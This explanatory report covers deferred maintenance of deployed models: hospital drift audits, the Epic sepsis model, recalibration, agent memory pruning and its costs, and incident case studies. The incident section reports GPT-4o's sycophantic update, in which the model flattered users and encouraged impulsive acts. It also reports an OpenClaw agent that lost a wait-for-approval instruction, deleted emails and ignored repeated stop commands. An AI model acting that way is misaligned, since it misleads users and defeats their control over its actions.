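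Other analyses of the 2024 survey give similar results. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also reports 58% for monitoring, which confirms the arithmetic but not that the hospitals answered truthfully. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which includes some hospitals whose models run outside their patient-record systems, puts the figure at 53%. About a third of the hospitals in that analysis did none of the three checks on most of their models.

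The share of hospitals that run scheduled drift audits is probably well below 58%. The survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated or monitored after launch, so a single check in the first month would count. It did not ask how often hospitals repeated the check, what they found, or whether they recalibrated their models. Only about half of hospitals replied. The researchers adjusted for size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for the chance that careful hospitals may be more willing to answer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence on the monitoring of clinical AI in live use.

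Monitoring varies with a hospital's resources. After launch, 62% of hospitals in a larger system monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figure was 65% for hospitals with 400 beds or more and 53% for those with fewer than 100. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models did more accuracy and bias testing in 2023.

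Some of this gap may come from hospitals sensibly putting off audits, since an audit protects fewer patients at a small hospital, and hospitals in a system can share one team of analysts. But these reasons don't make patients at an independent hospital any safer, and the hospital may be using a model that its supplier developed on a very different population.

Monitoring was most common among for-profit hospitals: 81% reported it, compared with 56% of non-profit and 48% of government hospitals. We would expect the opposite if profit-seeking owners generally skipped work that customers can't see. However, the rates for for-profit hospitals were almost identical for accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%). This suggests that a few chains each gave the same answers for many hospitals, so the 81% may reflect the policies of a handful of companies.

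Hospitals are meanwhile adopting new systems quickly. Generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, was built into patient records at about 32% of hospitals in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The paper doesn't cover monitoring. In the 2024 data, 61% of hospitals that did just one of the three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Early adoption is therefore not simply a sign of carelessness, though careful hospitals may take longer to adopt new tools.

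### The Epic sepsis model

Surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts of their practices, but outside tests of a widely used model can reveal problems that hospitals' checks missed. In 2018, Epic, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

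Outside researchers found much worse results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, from the University of Michigan in 2021, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's index of patients' deterioration scored 0.80 in its own tests and 0.79 in outside tests, but its end-of-life model scored 0.89 in its own tests and only 0.76 in outside tests. A hospital could not have known which of Epic's figures to trust without testing the models itself.

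Drift was probably not the main problem with the sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that its design was partly to blame. For example, the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Flaws like this are present from the start, so a local test soon after launch could have found them. Wong and colleagues say hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

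Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems while the old version ran in the background. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Part of the gain may come from the local tuning. The tests also covered the period right after each site switched, so they provide little evidence of how well the new version will perform over time.

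Even with the new version, each hospital needs to set its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to send alerts at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

By August 2025, three years after Epic released a better model, 95 healthcare organisations used it but more than 100 still used the old one. This is good evidence that organisations put off maintenance, but weaker evidence that they do too little of it, because switching takes work and some hospitals may give the alerts so little attention that better ones would change nothing. The delay is hard to justify where doctors do rely on the old alerts.

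Providers have their own reasons to avoid local tuning. Nigam Shah, quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says companies have an economic incentive to build a model once and sell it ten times. Epic's second version addressed outside researchers' criticisms of the first. Concern for its reputation may therefore push a provider to improve a model, but in this case the improvement took years and depended on researchers publishing their findings.

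### What audits cost and how often models need correcting

Few figures exist for the cost of monitoring programmes. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, radiologists said they lacked the resources to monitor AI properly. They wanted hospitals to appoint a lead for each project and set aside time for the role in that person's job plan. One described the amount of work in an AI project as "unbelievable". Staff time may therefore cost more than software, though interviews can't establish how much more.

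The cost also depends on how often a model needs correcting. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied this with a model that predicts the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year, then compared ways of updating it from 2010 to 2015. Only 13.2% of the 10,948 patients from those later years died within a year, so a model left unchanged would overstate the risk.

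The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic measures how much predicted deaths differ from actual deaths across groups of patients.

| Strategy | Updates in six years | Brier score | Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
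| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 291 |
| Adjust the intercept every quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 29 |
| Adjust the intercept every year | 6 | 0.114 | 39 |
| Adjust the intercept every two years | 3 | 0.114 | 70 |
| Test every quarter, update if the test favours it | 12 | 0.116 | 118 |
| Test every six months, update if the test favours it | 5 | 0.114 | 55 |
| Re-estimate the whole model every quarter | 24 | 0.118 | 358 |

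A simple adjustment once a year gave most of the benefit of adjusting every quarter. This helps hospitals with few analysts and weakens the argument that recalibration is too much work. On one measure, re-estimating the whole model every quarter was no better than leaving it alone, and on the other it was worse, because each quarter's data included only about 60 deaths.

Updating the model only when a test indicated a need halved the number of updates but gave worse results than a fixed quarterly adjustment. In 5 of the 12 updates, the test selected re-estimation of the whole model when there was too little data for it. This approach also saves less work than it seems to, because staff still have to collect outcomes for every test.

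The study makes frequent updates look more useful than they would be in practice. It corrected the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a real hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived. An alarm that triggers recalibration should work better when outcomes arrive quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients. After every 500 new patients, software checked the models' calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the models only if the error passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the original ones, at a time when treatments and survival were changing fast.

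Whether better calibration is worth paying for depends on how people use the model. Adjusting the intercept barely affects how well the transplant model ranks patients, so it would do little to improve decisions about who receives a lung. But US authorities also use predicted survival to judge transplant centres. When survival improves everywhere, an outdated model makes an average centre look better than it is.

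### Why audits go missing

Hospitals might skip audits because they gain nothing from them, because they lack skilled staff, an agreed method or data on actual outcomes, or because nobody is responsible for a model after launch. The evidence so far counts against some of these explanations more than others.

If hospitals neglected audits because patients bear the harm, they should take more care over models that affect their own income. Nong's team found something closer to the reverse. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them to automate billing. This is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because hospitals answered for all their models together, so the survey compares different hospitals, not different models in the same hospital. Billing errors can also favour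 the hospital, which would reduce its interest in finding them.

Lack of skill could explain the differences in testing between rich and poor hospitals, and Nong's team thinks it also explains why hospitals that don't build models test less. But a hospital that builds its own model also has no supplier to rely on for testing. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing whether a hospital audits the models it built and the ones it bought. The same staff could check both, so if they audited only the models the hospital built, lack of skill would not be the reason.

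The lack of an agreed audit method is a real difficulty. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.72 when they counted every score produced during a stay. An auditor who required 0.75 could pass or fail the model depending on the method. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, says that researchers still need to establish which measures should trigger action. For ordinary risk scores, however, the lack of an agreed method is a poor excuse for doing nothing. QRISK's developers update it every year, and a simple adjustment worked well for the transplant model. The excuse is more convincing for systems that write clinical notes, because a note rarely has a single right answer.

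Missing outcomes can't explain every case either. A national registry records whether US lung-transplant patients survive, yet the official score that helps allocate lungs was updated only twice in the decade after its adoption in 2005. Hospitals can also usually tell from their own records whether a patient developed sepsis. Missing outcomes are probably a bigger obstacle with outpatients, who may go to a different hospital when they fall ill.

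On paper, nearly every hospital has someone responsible for its models. Chang and colleagues found that 74% made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, and only 3% chose "none of the above". Shared responsibility can work well, and banks, for example, aim to have front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check their models. But it can also let each group assume another is doing the work, which might explain why 18% of hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models. The survey covered both accountability and monitoring, so researchers could test whether hospitals with one accountable group monitor more than those with four.

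An experiment would tell these explanations apart more reliably. A supplier could send ready-made drift reports to a random half of its hospital customers. If those hospitals recalibrated more often than the rest, then cost or a lack of skill or methods had been holding them back. If they ignored reports of serious drift, it would be more likely that incentives were weak or that nobody was responsible for recalibration. The supplier could then pay for a few hours a week of one named person's time at some of the hospitals that ignored the reports, and see whether that person acted on them.

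## Does pruning an agent's memory pay for itself?

A shop has a more direct reason to prune its agent's memory than a hospital has to recalibrate a risk score. If the agent sends a parcel to an old address, the shop has to send another one. Pruning pays for itself if the mistakes it prevents would cost the shop more than the pruning does. But pruning can also cause mistakes, and some methods caused a lot of them in experiments in 2026.

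### What goes wrong when a store only grows

Chauhan and colleagues tested an agent that kept every note from long conversations. The agent accumulated 675 notes but retrieved only five for each question, so useful notes became harder to retrieve as similar ones accumulated. It also gave outdated notes as much weight as current ones. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 58% as conversations ran past 100 turns.

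The agent also repeated its own failures. Suppose the shop's agent tries and fails to refund an expired card, and the software stores a record of the attempt. When another customer has an expired card, the software retrieves that record because it looks relevant, and the agent may try the same thing again. In tests on programming and question answering, such repeats made up 5.9 to 6.7% of all attempts.

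### How a clean-up cycle works

Chauhan and colleagues' clean-up cycle replaces the records of similar failures with a single rule. If three of the shop agent's last ten tasks were failed refunds to expired cards, for example, the rule might be to offer store credit instead. Once the rule has held in three different contexts, the software extends it to a whole category of tasks. After five, it extends the rule to all tasks.

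Rules also fade. A rule that starts with weight P₀ at time t₀ has, at a later time t, the weight

P₀ × δ^⌊(t − t₀)/W⌋

W is the length of one ageing step, δ is the share of a rule's weight that remains after each step, and the brackets round down to whole steps. If δ is 0.5 and W is 100 tasks, a rule that has gone unconfirmed for 250 tasks has a quarter of its original weight. The software drops a rule once its weight falls below a threshold.

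In a simulation based on 19,008 real software problems, the cycle raised the share solved from 40.0% to 49.1% and left 30.6% fewer stored entries. The gain was 5.4 points on problems that should take a person under 15 minutes and 13.2 points on those that should take over four hours. A simulation is weak evidence of what a working programming agent would gain. On questions about long conversations, the cycle raised accuracy by 7.6 points to 72.8%.

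In one of those conversations, the agent was already getting 35% of the answers wrong. The software ran 21 clean-ups, removed 43% of the store and left accuracy 19.5 points lower than if it had kept everything. Chauhan and colleagues had assumed that a note involved in a failure had caused it. That is reasonable if the note is out of date, but not if the question is hard. Deleting good notes probably led to more wrong answers, which could have set off further clean-ups.

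Even when a fact has changed, it can be hard to know what to delete. The researchers tested this on 1,363 items in which newer information replaced older information. Keeping everything gave 80.6% consistent answers, looking for conflicts by keyword gave 79.5%, and having a language model look for them gave 92.5%. The language model also beat a method that was given the changed facts in advance and discarded every document containing an old one, which scored 88.4%. A message such as "I've moved from Elm Street to Oak Street" contains the old address, so that method discards the new address along with it.

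### Deleting notes and rewriting them

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that rewriting notes does more damage than deleting them. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 of the chosen puzzles without memory. The researchers then had it work through the same puzzles repeatedly and update its notes after each one, given the correct solution each time. After ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the detailed results support 54% solved.

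Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved exaggerates any later fall in accuracy, because some of the successes were luck. But accuracy, averaged over ten runs, also fell on a wider set of 33 puzzles, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. And when GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The damage therefore came from repeatedly updating the notes, not from the puzzles or the solutions.

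To find out which part of updating did the harm, the researchers restricted what the model could do to its notes.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add notes and rewrite old ones | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

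Letting the agent delete notes raised accuracy by 14 points over letting it add notes with the old ones in view, while letting it rewrite notes lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Firms may buy both as memory clean-up, but the two therefore need separate tests. Deleting a note leaves the others unchanged, whereas rewriting can introduce an error into a good note, and the next rewrite then starts from the faulty version.

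Rewritten notes often lost the conditions under which they applied. For example, if a rewrite dropped the word "damaged" from a shop's rule on replacing damaged goods within seven days, the agent would offer replacements to anyone who had bought something in the past week. In an online-shopping test, one bad note led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something, and deleting that note improved the agent's success rate.

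More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four newer models inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still a net gain. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where it had started.

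*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, by Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), found a similar contrast between removing duplicates and merging notes. The test used 500 questions about people's past chats. Keeping everything gave 78.4% accuracy, and removing near-duplicates gave 76.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Merging similar passages into summaries cut accuracy to 48.4%.

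Removing duplicates was more useful on 120,000 records of activity in a Microsoft software project, where much of the material was repetitive. It shrank the store by 58% and raised its precision, a measure of how well the store holds records that later activity refers to, from 75.4% to 97.2%. No agent used the records in this test, so the result does not establish that an agent would work better.

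Deleting too much also does harm. With much longer chat histories, limiting the store to 200,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) made no clear difference to accuracy, but limiting it to 25,000 cut accuracy from 71.2% to 38.8%.

These results fit better with the gains Chauhan and colleagues found than they first seem to. Chauhan and colleagues' cycle is closer to adding and deleting notes than to constantly rewriting them. Also, a raw record of a solved puzzle stays correct forever, while a customer's address can go out of date, so the advantage of keeping raw records is probably smaller for a shop.

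### What the work costs

Many memory systems call a language model after every exchange to extract facts and merge them with older notes. In *RecMem*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens this uses on conversations averaging 16,000 tokens. Mem0, a popular system, used about 1.52 million tokens to build its memory of each conversation, roughly 95 times the conversation's length. The RecMem system stores each exchange as it is and calls the model only when several similar exchanges have built up. It used 193,000 tokens, 87% fewer, and answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for Mem0.

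The obvious alternative to a memory system is to have the model read the whole history before every answer. Dai and colleagues' figures let us calculate how many questions a customer must ask before a memory system uses fewer tokens than rereading the history each time.

| Average history | System | Tokens to build the memory | Tokens saved per question | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
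| 16,000 tokens | Mem0 | 1,521,000 | 29,400 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | RecMem | 193,000 | 28,800 | 7 |
| 115,000 tokens | Mem0 | 1,627,000 | 110,300 | 15 |
| 115,000 tokens | RecMem | 365,000 | 106,400 | 4 |

If a shop's customers ask two questions and leave, the memory system would never save as many tokens as it uses. Reading everything was also slightly more accurate for the shorter histories, at 84%. For the longer ones, it was right only 66% of the time, while RecMem was right 77% of the time and used fewer tokens. These calculations treat all tokens as equally expensive, although providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

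Working in larger batches seems to save money without making answers worse. *LycheeMemory V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that waits for the topic of a conversation to change, then writes notes on the whole stretch at once. Compared with A-Mem, a system that runs after every exchange, it used 86% fewer tokens on the shorter conversations and 76% fewer on the longer ones, and was more accurate on both.

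Pruning saves very little on storage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists the price of Amazon's cloud memory service as $0.75 a month per 1,000 long-term notes and $0.50 per 1,000 retrievals, regardless of how many notes are stored. A firm would pay $75 a month to store 100,000 notes, and removing 30% of them would save it $22.50 a month.

The clean-up would cost more than that. *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a guide by AWS engineers republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, estimates that cleaning up 100,000 notes nightly could cost $50 to $100 a month in model calls. To break even, the shop would then need to avoid mistakes worth about $28 to $78 a month. If a misdirected parcel costs it $15, it would have to prevent two to six of them a month, which a shop with that many notes could probably do.

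Whether pruning pays for itself depends more on staff time than on the price of tokens. If an engineer spends one day a month checking the clean-up, at $600 a day, the shop has to avoid about 42 to 46 misdirected parcels to break even. A large retailer might still save money, but a small one could reasonably decide not to bother. The AWS engineers suggest that agents with few users start with little more than an age limit on notes.

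Providers sell agent memory mostly on what it saves the customer. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who reports 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost. Anthropic presumably chose a customer with good results, and the figures measure the effect of having a memory, not of pruning it. But if many firms can expect even a fraction of those savings, they have a strong reason to keep the memory accurate.

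### What providers do automatically

By late 2026, the large providers had automated much of the work of merging notes but left most decisions about deletion to their customers. AWS extracts new notes from conversations in the background and merges them with existing ones. It does not delete old notes automatically, so the engineers' guide shows customers how to build a nightly job to do it. The job deletes notes older than 90 days, scores the rest for relevance, merges low-scoring notes in groups of ten and deletes the originals.

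The relevance score is

0.4e^(−kd) + 0.35e^(−ka) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1)

where d is the number of days since the software created the note, a the number of days since it last retrieved the note, and n the number of times it has retrieved it. With the default settings k is about 0.027, and the job merges notes that score below 0.3. A note about a customer's nut allergy that nobody has needed for 35 days scores 0.29, so the job would merge it with others and might lose the detail. A wrong address that is 60 days old, but that the agent has used 50 times, most recently yesterday, scores 0.67 and stays. The formula measures how much the agent uses a note, which is a poor guide to whether the note is true or important.

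The guide recommends asking the agent the same test questions before and after each clean-up. In its example, one answer's quality score falls from 0.74 to 0.71, which still passes because the minimum is 0.60. If the score fell that much every night, the answer would pass for four nights and fail on the fifth. A shop would notice the decline sooner if it also compared each result with a fixed baseline, as in a drift audit.

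Google's Memory Bank can create notes after each turn or at the end of a conversation, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*. It updates or deletes existing notes when new information makes them obsolete. But Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* explains that notes do not expire with age unless the customer sets a limit. By default, the service checks new information against only the latest version of a note. Customers can have it check more of the note's history, which makes it better at telling a lasting change from a one-off but uses more tokens. Memory Bank was free until 28 January 2026, according to G-gen's *Vertex AI Agent Engineの料金変動* (2025), a notice from a Google Cloud partner in Japan.

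Anthropic sells memory clean-ups as a separate job. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a Claude model reads the existing memory store and up to 100 past conversations, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. Customers pay the normal token price of the model they choose, so the cost rises with the number and length of the conversations. They can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The job leaves the original store unchanged, so a customer can undo a bad clean-up. Anthropic still calls the feature a research preview, so many firms may be waiting to see how well it works.

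### When waiting is sensible

A firm that postpones rewriting its agent's notes may be making the right choice. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, notes that the model wrote in one pass were better than notes it updated after every puzzle. Waiting also saves tokens and, as long as the firm keeps the raw records, lets it use any better methods developed later. Storing 100,000 notes for another year costs $900 at AWS's prices. If the firm rewrites the notes and discards the records, it cannot recover details lost in the rewrite.

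Raw records aren't enough on their own, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they grow without limit and an agent can't easily apply them to new situations. The case for postponing rewriting also doesn't apply to deleting a note that the shop knows is wrong, because deleting it costs almost nothing and the note could cause another mistake tomorrow.

Some systems that write a note only after several similar exchanges may also overlook rare instructions. Dai and colleagues warn that RecMem, one such system, could miss a safety instruction that a user gives only once. The agent can still retrieve the original exchange, but RecMem never links it to related events. A shop can reduce this risk by having staff add such rules to the agent's standing instructions, where no clean-up can remove them.

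### Notes that harm somebody else

Shops, at least large ones, will probably do the pruning that prevents their own mistakes, but they may not do the pruning that mainly protects other people. Suppose a customer once told the agent that her husband could ask about her orders. They have since separated, but the note remains, and the agent tells him her new address. From the shop's point of view, the agent has answered a question correctly. A clean-up cycle that starts from failures, like that of Chauhan and colleagues, would never examine the note, because the software recorded no failure.

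Personal data about former customers creates a similar problem. Suppose the shop holds ten notes on each of 10,000 people who no longer buy from it, and storing the notes costs $900 a year. If 5% of these people return each year, and the notes make each return worth $4 more to the shop, the notes bring in $2,000 a year, and the shop gains $1,100 after storage by keeping them. But suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the notes leak, which would cost each person $50 on average. The expected harm is then $5,000 a year, which is more than the shop gains. If the shop bears less than 22% of that harm, it will keep the notes, and this would be under-maintenance.

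The default settings make this outcome more likely. Memory Bank collects names, relationships and important dates unless the customer tells it not to, and keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. AWS says new agents built with its command-line tool have memory switched on unless the developer turns it off. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore collects personal data without deciding when to delete it. Setting an age limit takes only a few lines of code, so the cost of the work can't explain why a firm would leave it undone for years.

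Precautions that make clean-ups safer for the firm can harm the people mentioned in the notes by keeping their personal information longer. Anthropic's job leaves the old store in place until somebody deletes it, and Memory Bank keeps earlier versions of notes for a year by default. Zhang and colleagues recommend preserving raw records, which contain even more personal detail. Du describes a general tension between keeping information that might be useful and being able to delete it when people ask.

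Merging notes makes deletion harder too. The AWS engineers' guide includes a program that finds and deletes every note stored under a customer's name. If the agent has turned her case into a general rule and stored it elsewhere, the program won't find that rule, even if it still contains something that identifies her. A shop could keep the original notes for 30 days, long enough to notice and undo a bad clean-up, and then delete them. The shop would lose the chance to apply better methods to the originals later, and most of the benefit of deleting them would go to its customers.

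## What do incident reports show?

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a check that nobody did. That doesn't prove that the missing check caused the accident, or that the firm skipped it to save money. An incident is the result of deferral only if people at the firm knew the task needed doing, they put it off to save money or time rather than simply forgetting it, and doing it would probably have prevented the harm or cut it short.

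The collapse of Berkeley's email system in 2011 probably passes this test, because the university knowingly turned down an upgrade to save money, and an upgraded system would probably have handled the disk failures better. The gamble may still have been reasonable.

Many incidents come from bad releases, in which a firm changes a working system and its testing fails to catch that the change makes the system worse. A firm that neglects maintenance instead leaves the system alone while the world around it changes. More testing before launch would not help a hospital that hasn't updated its risk score in five years.

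### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its software was an automated router, not a learning system, and it split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the loss back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

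In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the live servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August that server ran Power Peg without a working counter and turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

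Staff could have caught the mistake that morning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

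Missing the server was a release error, but it did so much damage only because the Power Peg code was still there. Knight chose to leave the code in place in 2003, though perhaps without realising that it was dangerous. Deleting it would almost certainly have prevented the loss, and the SEC says that having a second person check the servers could also have prevented it. The order doesn't explain why Knight left the code in place, so we can't tell whether Knight did so to save money or time. On the evidence in the order, Knight clearly meets one part of the test, arguably meets another, and doesn't meet the third.

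Fowler's advice that a firm can leave messy code alone if nobody touches it would have served Knight badly. Its Power Peg code cost almost nothing for nine years, then nearly half a billion dollars in one morning. Knight bore most of that loss itself, so harm to outsiders can't explain the neglect. Other investors did trade at distorted prices, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10%. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), far less than it had already lost.

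Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. It did review its controls regularly, but a firm can hold such reviews and still do very little upkeep. Knight's staff had to spend much of their time correcting and completing the list of controls, and they disagreed about whether they were supposed to judge the controls or just confirm that they existed.

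### Updates that made chatbots worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the update, though this doesn't tell us how much harm it did.

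OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its tests before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it.

This incident was mainly a bad release. The missing sycophancy test is closer to deferred maintenance, since keeping tests up to date is part of maintenance. But OpenAI doesn't say that it left the test out to save money or time, and the test might not have stopped the launch, because at the time the company used its tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block releases.

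The update was also partly maintenance, because one of its aims was to give the model fresher data. OpenAI thinks several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. A firm that updates its system more often therefore reduces the risk from stale information but has more chances to release a bad update.

Faults that affect few users can last much longer. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's public log, gives dates for several bugs in the company's Claude models. One lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. Earlier bugs in the larger Opus models had lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) on 12 September that it had found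 the causes and put fixes in place. Bugs like these seem to come from faulty changes rather than postponed maintenance.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Days | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to answer faster | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users preferred better answers to faster ones |
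| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | A bug repeated the clearing on every turn |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 4 | The quality of the code fell |

When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was meant to prune the agent's memory by deleting its earlier reasoning once, so that the session would be cheaper and faster to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

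Anthropic made the change to save money and time, but it did not skip any tests for that reason. The change contained a bug, yet it had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

Customers did some of the checking themselves. InfoQ (2026) describes how an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 uses of software tools and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Her work was close to a drift audit, and Anthropic didn't have to pay for it, but few hospital patients could check a risk score in this way.

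A scheduled drift audit of the version that customers used would have helped Anthropic with some of these problems. It could have caught the damage from the instruction to keep answers short, which later appeared as a 3% drop on one test in a wider set. But a drop that small is hard to distinguish from chance. If an agent completes 70% of its test tasks, a firm needs about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. It needs fewer if it gives both versions the same tasks. The audit would have missed the clearing bug, however many runs it included, unless testers had left some sessions idle for more than an hour.

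### An agent that lost an instruction

Another memory failure, in February 2026, involved OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked it to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and in a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to save space. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent kept going after she told it several times to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

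Du's hypothetical agent lost an instruction about a production database in the same way. Nobody had postponed upkeep in Yue's case. The software consolidated her agent's memory when it was supposed to but did it badly, and Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake", had tested the agent on too small an inbox.

In both of these memory incidents, the clean-up caused the damage. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that rewriting notes can be worse than keeping the raw records. But a failed clean-up happens at a particular moment, so it is easier to report than the effects of outdated notes. If a shop's agent sends a parcel to an outdated address, nobody is likely to write an incident report.

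### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, a US property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on houses it had priced partly by algorithm, which looks at first like a clear case of drift. The company had been buying, repairing and reselling houses since 2018. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) reported a loss of about $304 million on houses it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast at least $240 million more in the fourth. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

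*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) sets out a different account, from investors who sued the company. They allege that by spring 2021 the algorithm was underestimating how fast prices were rising, and that Zillow was missing its targets for buying houses. In June, Zillow announced an update that let the algorithm react faster to the market. That summer, according to the investors, managers also launched "Project Ketchup", which raised offers by an average of 4 to 8%, well above what the algorithm and the company's own analysts recommended. On a $400,000 house, that would be $16,000 to $32,000.

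Nobody has established which account is correct. The court's order doesn't confirm the allegations, because the judge had to treat them as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, reports a settlement, which still needs court approval and wouldn't establish the cause either.

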